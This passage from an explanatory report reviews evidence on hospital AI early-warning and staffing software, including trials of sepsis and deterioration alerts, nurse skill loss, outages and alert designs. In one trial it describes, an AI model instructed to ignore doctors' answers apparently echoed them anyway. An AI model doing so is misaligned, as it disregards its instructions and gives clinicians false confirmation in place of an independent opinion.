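| The software leaves shifts short of nurses | HCA nurses' accounts, which HCA disputes | Alleged |
| Nurses short of staff leave care undone | ISRCTN results, from nurses' own reports | Measured as an association |
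| Nurses with more patients respond to alarms more slowly | Films at one children's hospital | Measured as an association |
| Nurses with less time miss or fail to chart early signs | The two rows above | Inferred |
| Missing entries lower the recorded acuity | Nurses' accounts and the way the software works | Inferred |
| Patients are more likely to die where there are fewer nurses | Mostly observational studies | Measured as an association |

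Whether the cycle can start depends on where the acuity rating comes from. The English model uses age, diagnosis and the first NEWS, so its rating would hardly change if nurses fell behind with charting later in the stay or if the patient got worse. At Palo Alto, the charge nurse enters the acuity, so the estimate can rise as soon as she realises that a patient is worse, even if nobody has charted it. Only software that continuously reads the nurses' entries is fully exposed to the cycle. Even then, the regular vital signs that hospitals require will eventually raise the rating if the patient keeps deteriorating. The most likely harm is therefore a delay, during which the ward has too few nurses just as the patient starts to need more care.

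### Whether charge nurses lose the skill of judging workload

A charge nurse estimating how many nurses a ward needs has to know which patients are likely to get worse, which colleagues can cope with them, and how much work the afternoon's admissions will bring. If software makes this estimate for years, she might lose the skill, and junior nurses might never learn it. No study appears to have measured charge nurses' estimates before and after a hospital introduced such software, so any conclusion about skill loss has to rest on how the software changes their work.

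Charge nurses have unusually good conditions for learning to judge workload, because they do it every shift and find out within hours whether the ward coped. Software that only adds up the charge nurse's ratings, as at Palo Alto, leaves most of this practice in place. At UCSF, she must still know the patients well enough to reject a bad suggestion, although she may stop checking suggestions that are usually sensible. Timpani mainly takes over the monthly schedule. A manager who no longer spends 10 to 20 hours a month on it loses practice at fitting shifts together, but that has little to do with judging how sick patients are.

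Fully automating the ratings would take away more, because to rate a patient properly, a nurse has to consider whether that patient is stable, more dependent than yesterday or at risk of deteriorating. On a busy ward, this may be the only time when one experienced person considers every patient in turn. Meredith and colleagues regard the ratings, which may take a senior nurse half an hour a day, as a nonclinical task that software could remove. Saving that time would be useful, and some nurses probably fill in the ratings without much thought. But if software supplies the ratings, the hospital would have to make sure that the nurse spends some of the saved time on the patients.

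Charge nurses can also keep the skill but lose the chance to use it. *I’m a neurology ICU nurse*, by Michael Kennedy and Isobel Cockerell, describes an acuity score with no upper limit that nobody on the unit understood. Nurses could no longer use a patient's score to show that he was too sick to share a nurse with other patients. Kennedy's colleagues apparently still knew which patients needed more care, but the hospital used a score they could neither explain nor challenge. In some places, laws and union contracts determine whether a charge nurse can change such a score. If she can't, she has less reason to make her own estimate, which could eventually weaken the skill too.

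## Whether alert systems improve patient outcomes

Alerts that are often wrong can still be worth having if they save enough lives. To find out, researchers must estimate what would have happened to the same patients without the alert. A randomized trial does this best because it assigns the alert to patients or wards at random. Without randomization, researchers compare hospitals, wards or periods and adjust for the differences they can measure. The CONCERN trial was randomized, but most of the best-known results come from weaker designs.

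### Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor

Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California use a system called the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. It uses laboratory results, vital signs, neurological status and other illnesses, and sends an alert when the risk reaches 8%. At that threshold, the system produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches 49% of deteriorations, according to *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

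In a pilot at two hospitals, ward staff could see the scores on their own screens. *What do we do after the pilot is done* describes how Kaiser then removed the scores from those screens and had an off-site nurse read the patient's chart after each alert. If the chart supports the alert, the off-site nurse calls the hospital's rapid response nurse, who examines the patient and consults the doctor. The doctor may start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation.

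The rapid response nurse has three hours to act and record the action, and the remote nurse checks that this has happened. AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) reports that compliance was over 90% and that each hospital needed 4.2 full-time nursing posts for the response. At 40 hours a week each, these posts provide 168 hours, enough to keep one nurse on duty around the clock, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. These nurses have no regular patients of their own.

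Kaiser introduced the system at its other 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. This let Escobar and colleagues compare patients at hospitals that already had the system with patients at hospitals still waiting for it, where they calculated afterwards who would have triggered an alert. Of 548,838 hospitalizations, 43,949 reached the alert threshold, including 15,487 at hospitals where the system was active. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients died where the system was active, compared with 20.4% where it was not.

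The table gives the relative risks, adjusted for age, diagnosis, severity of illness and trends over time. A figure below 1 means a lower risk in the hospitals with the system.

| Outcome within 30 days | Patients who reached the threshold | Patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Intensive care | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |

The right-hand column is useful because the hospitals were also changing in other ways during these years. If generally better care had caused the fall in deaths, patients who never triggered an alert should have benefited too, but their death rate hardly changed. This makes the alert system a more likely cause, though general improvements could have helped the sickest patients most.

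There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. The order in which hospitals got the system was random for only the first three and based on practical considerations for the rest. Escobar and colleagues found no meaningful changes in treatment or in how often staff measured vital signs, so they cannot say how the system saved lives. They accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could explain the result. They also counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. If follow-up stopped when the study ended, this would slightly favour the system, because more hospitals had it by then, but it could have affected only about one in 15 of the system's flagged patients.

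The researchers project that the system would prevent 520 deaths a year across all the hospitals, most of which had it for only part of the study. Applying their adjusted difference of 3.8 percentage points to the 15,487 hospitalizations with an active alert gives about 590 deaths avoided in two and a half years, and even half that number would be a large benefit.

### What a false alert costs at Kaiser

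Elven Mitchell, the intensive care nurse in Modesto who estimates that about half of the alerts are false, also serves on his hospital's rapid response team, so he sees alerts after remote nurses have screened them. Kaiser Permanente says this screening spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions, while Mitchell says the remaining checks pull nurses away from patients already at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its tools and leaves decisions to care teams, but it didn't give the share of screened alerts that turn out to be false.

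Being correct for half of its alerts would be a good result for such software. A patient who has just reached the threshold has an 8% risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours, so about 11 of every 12 such patients will not deteriorate in that time. Mitchell probably counts an alert as correct whenever the patient needed attention, which is a looser and arguably fairer test.

An alert can also be false in the short term but still identify a very ill patient. A rapid response nurse may find the patient stable and the trip unnecessary that day, but one in five flagged patients at the comparison hospitals died within 30 days.

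Mitchell's estimate and the study's result can both be right. Kaiser Permanente reports more than 16,000 alerts a year at its 21 hospitals, or about two per hospital per day. If half are false, staff at each hospital make roughly one needless assessment a day. A mortality difference of 3.8 percentage points means one death avoided for every 26 flagged patients, or, at that rate of false alerts, about 13 false alerts per death avoided. The difference already includes any harm from drawing nurses away from other flagged patients, because the study counted those patients' deaths too.

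### TREWS and the problem of comparing responders

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, has been better than most alerts at getting clinicians' attention. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* covers two years at five hospitals, where the system screened 469,419 encounters and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the ones they evaluated. The system detected 82% of sepsis cases.

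The system was this accurate partly because, at clinicians' request, the version in use held back its alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. The delay removes many false alerts, but by then a clinician may already suspect sepsis. The 38% is also based on clinicians' judgments, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for Epic's models, which researchers checked against formal definitions.

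In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* study, Adams, Henry and colleagues examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for severity, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the result shows that patients did better when someone responded quickly, not how they would have done without an alert. A doctor may confirm an obvious case within minutes and hesitate over an unusual one that is harder to treat. A nurse with too many patients may be slow to open the alert and slow with everything else. The researchers could adjust for how ill the patients were, but much less well for how busy the staff were.

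*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* has a more serious version of the same weakness. Of 35,627 ward admissions, 2,906 triggered an alert. The researchers compared the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the other 1,497, whom they labeled "usual care". About 15 patients in the first group (1.06%) and about 31 in the second (2.07%) had cardiac arrests. But unless the researchers excluded them, patients whose hearts stopped before staff responded would have been counted in the second group, which alone could produce much of the difference.

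### CHARTWatch in Toronto

CHARTWatch runs on the general internal medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Every hour, it sorts patients into risk groups and pages the doctors and the charge nurse about anyone at high risk. The charge nurse also gets an email twice a day about all the ward's patients, according to *From compute to care*. Nurses use the risk groups when deciding whom to watch closely and how to divide the patients among themselves.

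Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reported a 26% reduction, which many news outlets repeated. The figure comes from Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024), who compared the ward before and after CHARTWatch was launched. Deaths among patients not in palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of admissions, an adjusted relative risk of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00).

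The researchers also followed wards at the same hospital that did not have the alerts. The study covered 13,649 admissions to the general ward and 8,470 to the comparison wards. Deaths fell in the comparison wards too, from 2.1% to 1.9%. A difference-in-differences analysis, which adjusts for that decline, gave a relative risk of 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.24. The alerts may have halved deaths on the general ward or raised them by about a quarter, so the study is compatible with a large benefit but does not establish one.

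The choice of outcome adds to the doubt. If an alert prompts a conversation that moves a dying patient to palliative care, the count of deaths outside palliative care can fall without anyone living longer. Kaiser's result is less open to this objection because Escobar and colleagues counted a death after an alert even if the patient had since chosen comfort care.

### What the randomized trials found

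Randomized trials of alerts have produced mixed results. Escobar and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Kollef and colleagues in which a rapid response team received real-time alerts for some patients but not others. Patients in the alert group went home sooner, but the groups did not differ in deaths or transfers to intensive care. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it could have missed a modest effect on mortality.

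*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care had examined patient outcomes or treatment. In the one randomized trial, at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when the alert was used, compared with about 60% when it was not. Faster treatment should help patients, but this result does not show that more of them survived.

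Epic's first sepsis model, despite its poor accuracy, also sped up treatment in one randomized study of about 600 patients in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Ohio. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 without. Siwicki reports Epic's summary that patients also did better, without an increase in harmful treatment. The alert went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and a pharmacist who prepares the drug early can save time even if the doctor has already recognised the sepsis.

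A much larger randomized trial in Saudi Arabia, published by Arabi and colleagues in *JAMA*, found fewer deaths with a sepsis alert. The researchers switched on an electronic sepsis screen in 45 wards of five hospitals in a random order. Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the screen on (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). The screen used a simple points rule based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. Getting someone to the patient may therefore matter more for outcomes than having a sophisticated model.

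### Why a good result may not carry over

None of these studies tested software alone. At Kaiser, the package included a remote nurse, a rapid response nurse with no other patients, palliative care seven days a week, and training. Any of these might have saved lives without the alert. To separate the effects, a hospital system would have to give some hospitals only the extra nurses and others both the nurses and the alert.

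A hospital that installs only the software may see little benefit. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change with an automated version of NEWS. The number of alerts frustrated nurses, who largely ignored them. Kaiser can spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which a single hospital could not do. Its patients were also insured members of a closely coordinated health system.

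*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* compares TREWS with Epic's model and says a major reason for TREWS's better results is that nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it from the start. It acknowledges that the two systems also differ in training data, definition of sepsis and institutional support. The explanation is plausible, since clinicians at least opened most of TREWS's alerts, but with only two systems and so many differences, nobody can tell how much the nurses' involvement contributed.

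### Whether lost skill matters if the software is better

If some alert systems do save lives, a hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill. Rosenbluth's *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* quotes Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, responding to the Polish colonoscopy study: "So what? Is that important?" He gave the example of the stethoscope. Many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart without one, as doctors did in the 1700s, and nobody thinks patients are worse off.

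Doctors can safely depend on stethoscopes because almost every doctor has one and can tell at once when it's broken. A stethoscope also extends the doctor's hearing without offering a diagnosis. To be as safe to depend on, an alert system must be available whenever patients need it and have few blind spots, and someone must still be able to detect its errors.

The clearest failing of today's ward alerts is that they miss many deteriorating patients, which matters even if the software never goes down. Suppose nurses would notice 70 of every 100 deteriorating patients without software, and the software catches 49, as Kaiser's does. Suppose also that the software is equally likely to catch the patients nurses notice and those they miss.

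| Patients nurses notice themselves | Noticed by nurses or software | Noticed during an outage |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 84.7 | 70 |
| 50 of 100 | 74.5 | 50 |
| 41 of 100 | 69.9 | 41 |

The second row supports Wachter up to a point. Nurses who had lost more than a quarter of their skill would still do better with the software than fully skilled nurses without it. The hospital would have been better off never installing it only if they noticed fewer than about 41 patients. But the first row is better than both, and the loss of skill means that about ten more patients in every 100 are missed when the software is working normally. If the software caught 95 of 100, the same loss would mean only one more missed patient.

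The software probably catches many of the same patients nurses do, because both respond to abnormal vital signs. Adding it would then help less than if it caught different patients, and skilled nurses would matter more. *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, by Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, also reports that simple scores have generally been less accurate than doctors and nurses.

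Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital London, argues that such software still needs human oversight. Developers train a model on data from a particular period, and it may do worse as conditions change. Even different lighting can make an image-reading system's results badly wrong. Ahmad asked how he would spot the errors if he lost his own skills.

A hospital can catch false alerts without every nurse keeping this ability. Kaiser relies on a small group of remote and rapid response nurses to do so. These nurses are much less able to catch problems the software misses, because they examine a patient only after an alert or a concern from someone on the ward. When there is no alert, the bedside nurse is usually the only person who could notice the problem.

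Wachter accepts that lost skill could be dangerous while only some hospitals have the tools, since a doctor used to them may take a job at a hospital without them. He also doubts that doctors would notice their own decline. A nurse who moved to such a hospital could therefore overestimate how well she would manage.

### When the computers fail

Hospitals that have the software can also lose it suddenly. In May 2024, a ransomware attack locked staff at Ascension, a chain of about 140 American hospitals, out of their electronic health records. They went back to paper, and Ascension did not finish restoring the records everywhere until mid-June. Clinicians told KFF Health News about medication errors and delayed or lost laboratory results.

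An alert system that reads the electronic record cannot work when the record is down. During those weeks, a hospital with such a system would have had to rely on nurses to notice deterioration while they also had to write everything by hand and wait longer for test results. The reports from Ascension do not show how many deteriorating patients staff missed. Because so many other systems were also down, the effect of losing the alerts would be hard to isolate.

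Five weeks is about 10% of a year. In the example above, nurses who noticed only 50 patients on their own would have to be without the software for about 18% of the year before they did worse overall than skilled nurses who had never had it. So rare outages alone do not refute Wachter's argument. But they concentrate the harm on the patients who are in hospital at the time, because nurses would notice 50 patients instead of 70 when those patients had the least other protection.

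During an outage, staff know that the software is down. If only the connection that supplies laboratory results fails, the scores may stay low and no alert appears, just as on a quiet night. The developers of CHARTWatch consider a downtime plan a crucial step in introducing their system. The plan can tell nurses what to do once they know the software has stopped, but when the failure is silent, someone first has to notice that a patient looks too ill for such a low score.

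## Alert designs that keep clinicians examining the patient

How a hospital uses its alerts partly determines whether a nurse notices that a patient looks too ill for a low score. The hospital can change how many alerts it sends, who receives them, and what clinicians must do before or after reading one. The table lists five designs, some with results from real wards and others with evidence only from vignettes, which are written cases that clinicians judge with no other patients waiting.

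| Design | Failure it targets | Tested on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer and graded alerts | Alert fatigue | Stored ward data, and wards as part of larger packages | Missed cases |
| A dedicated nurse reviews alerts first | Alert fatigue, treatment based on false alerts | Hospitals, without full randomization | Nursing posts |
| Clinicians record their own judgement first | Automation bias, loss of practice | Vignettes | Time |
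| Explanations | Vague alerts, automation bias | Vignettes and a simulated intensive care room | Reading time, possible false reassurance |
| Nurse worry triggers a response | Patients the software misses | Wards, mainly as a predictor | More visits from doctors |

### Fewer and graded alerts

The simplest way to send fewer alerts is to raise the threshold. Van Rossum and colleagues simulated alerts from an hourly sensor score on the Dutch surgical wards and found that raising the threshold from 3 to 5 cut alerts from two to 1.2 per patient per day. On a ward of 28 patients, that would be about 34 alerts a day instead of 56. But the higher threshold flagged only 10 of 15 complications in the day before treatment, compared with 12 at the lower threshold.

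False alerts made up 85% of the total at the lower threshold and 83% at the higher one. Raising the threshold would help nurses who get too many alerts, but each alert would be only slightly more likely to be correct. Nurses who ignore alerts because most are false would probably keep ignoring them.

How often the software calculates the score can matter even more. Calculating it every minute produced up to 70 alerts per patient per day, because vital signs fluctuate and each brief rise in the score can cross the threshold. Averaging the readings over an hour smooths out these rises but also makes the score slower to reflect a sudden collapse.

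Hospitals also suppress repeat alerts. The eight-hour mute that Tuttle and colleagues simulated left Epic's sepsis alerts barely better than guessing. Van Rossum's team instead counted an alert only when the score rose above its previous level. Under this rule, a patient whose score stays at 5 doesn't set off the same alert every hour, but a rise from 5 to 7 sets off a new one. But if staff overlook the first alert for a patient who remains seriously ill at a steady score, they get no reminder.

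A hospital can show less urgent alerts without interrupting anyone, instead of dropping them. CONCERN displays a coloured icon, and CHARTWatch pages staff only about patients at high risk. Both systems had encouraging results, but neither study compared graded alerts with ungraded ones, so the grading may have contributed little to those results.

Published figures for Epic's Deterioration Index give an idea of what the quiet list would contain. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate. At a threshold of 54, the index would flag 24 of them, along with about 144 patients who do not deteriorate. Lowering the threshold to 41 would add 26 more of the deteriorating patients and about 640 others, or about 25 false flags for each correct one. Few hospitals could justify interrupting a nurse for these extra flags, but she could consult the list when deciding whom to see first. If she is too busy to open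 it, the list helps no more than a higher threshold would.

Suitable alert thresholds differ between hospitals, so each should choose its own in a silent trial. The trial delays any benefit to patients. It also can't show how staff will respond to live alerts, so a second test should follow to measure whether clinicians examine the flagged patients.

### Sending alerts to a dedicated nurse first

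Someone still has to sort the true alerts from the false ones, but it doesn't have to be the bedside nurse. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina gave this job to its rapid response nurses in November 2018, when it introduced Sepsis Watch in its emergency department, which has about 80,000 visits a year. Sepsis Watch's model estimates how likely each patient is to develop sepsis within four hours, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*.

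According to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, a nurse uses an app to review new patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis or are at high risk of doing so, and contacts the emergency doctor in charge of each one. If the doctor diagnoses sepsis, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list. The app then tracks whether staff complete the steps that Medicare measures, some within three hours and others within six, and the nurse helps with any that are missing.

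Besides changing the number of interruptions, Duke's procedure lets the doctor hear from a colleague who has reviewed the case and can answer questions, and treatment follows the doctor's diagnosis instead of the flag. Someone could also mention a dialysis catheter before anybody ordered fluids, whereas in Henderson, Adam Hart had to object after the charge nurse had already given the order.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, says the hospital has doubled its rate of completing the three-hour steps since the launch, but does not give the starting rate. The increase does not show how much the model contributed, because a nurse who follows up on missing treatment steps could raise the rate with any reasonable method of finding patients. It also does not prove that more patients survived.

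The trial registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, describes a plan to roll out the model in two sequential phases, without randomization. In the first phase, the model would notify the rapid response team through a dashboard. Because the roll-out was not randomized, other changes in the department over the same period could have affected the results. Most of the published accounts also come from Duke's own staff, including the implementation study by Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

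Duke was also a favourable place to try this. By the hospital's definition, more than 20% of adults admitted through its emergency department develop sepsis. The first version of Epic's model had a positive predictive value of 12% in Michigan. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that value would rise to about 33% at a prevalence of 20%. A nurse at a hospital with less sepsis would have to sort through more false flags for each true one.

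Valan and colleagues also reported the area under the precision-recall curve in their test of the Sepsis Watch model at four community emergency departments. This measure, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, ranged from 0.18 to 0.25, or about three to five false flags for each correct one. The dedicated nurse receives these false flags instead of her colleagues, so she could also develop alert fatigue, although she has time set aside to review them.

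The main cost is nurses' time, because the hospital has to fund posts for nurses who have no regular patients, as Kaiser does. If a hospital filled these posts by taking experienced nurses off the wards, the remaining nurses would be protected from false alerts but would have less time to observe patients.

### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

Clinicians who see the software's answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is cognitive forcing, a step that makes users think before they see or accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 members of the public. For each pictured meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI suggested replacements but picked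 the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the questions.

Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
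| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people still did much better with no AI. Across all questions, the steps made almost no difference. The figures imply that participants with a forcing step did slightly worse when the AI was right, with about 67% correct compared with 72% without one. A forcing step should therefore help most when the software is often wrong, as sepsis alerts are.

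The three steps worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants found the versions with a forcing step more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose a design by staff preference could end up with the less safe one.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps either before giving their own answers or afterwards, when they could still revise them. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for the trial. In both groups, the AI could produce a comparison of its opinion and the doctor's, with a critique of each diagnosis.

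On average, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% without AI and 82% after revising their answers. The 3-point difference in final scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

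This is limited evidence against asking for the doctor's judgement first, because the AI was unusually good at these cases. Its answers averaged 87%, and the researchers did not plant errors in them. Doctors lose little by following advice that good. Answering first is meant to protect against bad advice, so a fair test would need enough bad advice to measure that protection. The trial also did not measure whether either order preserved the doctors' unaided skill.

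Doctors who wrote down an answer first were still willing to revise it. Fourteen of these 43 doctors asked the AI nothing beyond the required steps, yet all 14 changed something after reading its opinion. In that group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. The researchers had instructed the AI to ignore the doctor's answer, but apparently it did not always do so. A second opinion that repeats the first can make a doctor more confident without adding any evidence. Ward software could have the same problem if nurses entered their judgement in a field the model reads, so the hospital would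 need to calculate the score without that field.

Doctors who answered first also took longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the others, though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. With 21 to 35 alerts per case of sepsis, as in the live test of Epic's second model, an extra 92 seconds per alert would add 32 to 54 minutes of work per case found. A quick judgement at the bedside should take less time than a written diagnosis, but the delay would come when a patient might need urgent help.

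A hospital could avoid most of this delay by asking nurses for their judgement before an alert appears. At the Mayo Clinic, nurses scored their worry at the start of each shift. If a hospital with alerts did the same, nobody would have to fill in a form during an emergency. A score entered six hours before an alert may be out of date, though. Nurses who can see the software's score all day may also copy it, so the hospital would have to hide it until they had entered their own.

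### Explaining the alert

Nurses at UC Davis Health found the BioButton's alerts hard to act on because they didn't specify what had changed. Suchi Saria, who directs the Machine Learning and Healthcare Lab at Johns Hopkins University, argues that an AI model should work like a well-trained team member. She told Scientific American that people won't use a model they find "unintelligible". An alert should name the signals behind it. If it shows that a patient's breathing has risen from 16 to 26 breaths a minute, the nurse can go to the patient and count, whereas a score of 60 gives her nothing specific to check.

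Saria's argument is mainly about whether staff will use the software. Many people also hope that explanations will help clinicians recognise when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read vignettes that gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

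Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, as reported by The Hospitalist.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
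|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models harmed diagnosis far more than the standard model helped it, mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases that the patients did not have. Explanations hardly reduced the harm, yet the researchers had tried to make the bias obvious. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

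This weakens the case for explanations as a safeguard but does not refute Saria's argument. Clinicians had to work out from a marked X-ray that the model had relied on the wrong part of the image, which is harder than checking a named vital sign. They were also answering a web survey, so they could not go back to the patient for new evidence, as a good ward alert should prompt clinicians to do.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. When the doctors saw an AI's recommendation, their fluid dose shifted by 90 millilitres an hour on average. When they also saw a list of the factors behind it, the shift was 85. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not predict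 how closely they followed the advice. Some said the listed factors made little physiological sense.

There was no agreed correct answer for these doses, so the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it made their doses more accurate. A good explanation should make doctors follow sound advice more and poor advice less, and these effects could cancel out in an average.

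The same team then compared safe and unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked the gaze of 19 doctors, who chose their doses before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change them. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average, compared with 704), and almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study.

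The doctors seem to have noticed something wrong with the dose without consulting the explanation. Choosing their own dose first may have helped by giving them a number for comparison. But every doctor chose first, so the study cannot show whether they would have been easier to mislead if they had not.

Explanations look better in studies that test only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers showed participants only correct suggestions. An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive, right or wrong, would do well in such a test. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found a low risk of bias in only eight studies. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI prediction.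 Adding an explanation raised accuracy to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Telling clinicians how far to trust a particular answer may work better than telling them how the AI reached it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomized trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. They judged six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors' did (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

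The ratings came from three other language models, so they can help only when those models detect the error. The models may detect a planted mistake more easily than one they would have made. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. A ward alert could easily include such a figure. If a sepsis alert showed that about one in eight similar alerts at that hospital had been correct, a charge nurse would at least know that it was not a diagnosis.

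Explanations of a model's predictions may be most useful before any clinician sees an alert. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign of approaching death. Developers can find and remove such a factor, but a nurse with several patients has little time to look for it. A hospital could also use explanations to check how often its sepsis alerts depend on a doctor's own order for blood cultures.

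### Making nurse worry a trigger for escalation

All of these designs start from the software's output, so they do little for a patient whose score stays low. A hospital can help these patients by letting a nurse's worry set off the same response as a high score. Many hospitals already accept worry as a reason to call the rapid response team, but this is weaker than requiring a response whenever a nurse records a worry. On the wards that van Rossum and colleagues studied, an early warning score of 3 was the threshold for calling a doctor, and a score of 5 was the threshold for calling the rapid response team. Nurses also recorded their worry on a paper checklist every shift, but only for the research.

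At the hospital near Brussels, responding to either NEWS or the nurses' scale would have meant seeing between 31 and 40 patients, depending on how many patients both flagged, instead of the 11 whom NEWS flagged. It would have caught at least 9 of the 10 serious events instead of 3. Clinicians would have examined about three to five more patients for each additional event caught. That ratio compares well with most sepsis alerts, although ten events are too few for a firm estimate.

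The Mayo study suggests that a firm trigger would mainly affect doctors, because the responsible clinician came to the bedside in fewer than half of the cases where a nurse's worry reached the maximum. Some of the nurses' calls probably needed no visit, but under a firm trigger the clinician would have to come anyway, or at least record why not. The trigger could also help nurses who now hesitate to call because they have only a feeling to report.

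In an emergency, this design can save time because the nurse can get help without waiting for a score to rise or completing a set of measurements. It also gives her a reason to keep looking at her patients, since the software can't enter her worry for her. However, doctors and rapid response teams would spend more time on patients who turn out to be stable.

A trigger could also make the worry score less accurate. At Mayo, the forms stayed out of the medical record, so nurses had no reason to score their worry too high or too low. If a doctor must come whenever the score is high, some nurses may enter a high score to get a routine question answered, and others may enter a low one to avoid annoying a colleague at night. A hospital could measure both effects by introducing the trigger on randomly chosen wards and comparing scores, doctors' visits and patient outcomes there with those on the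 other wards.

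## Practising and testing skills without the software

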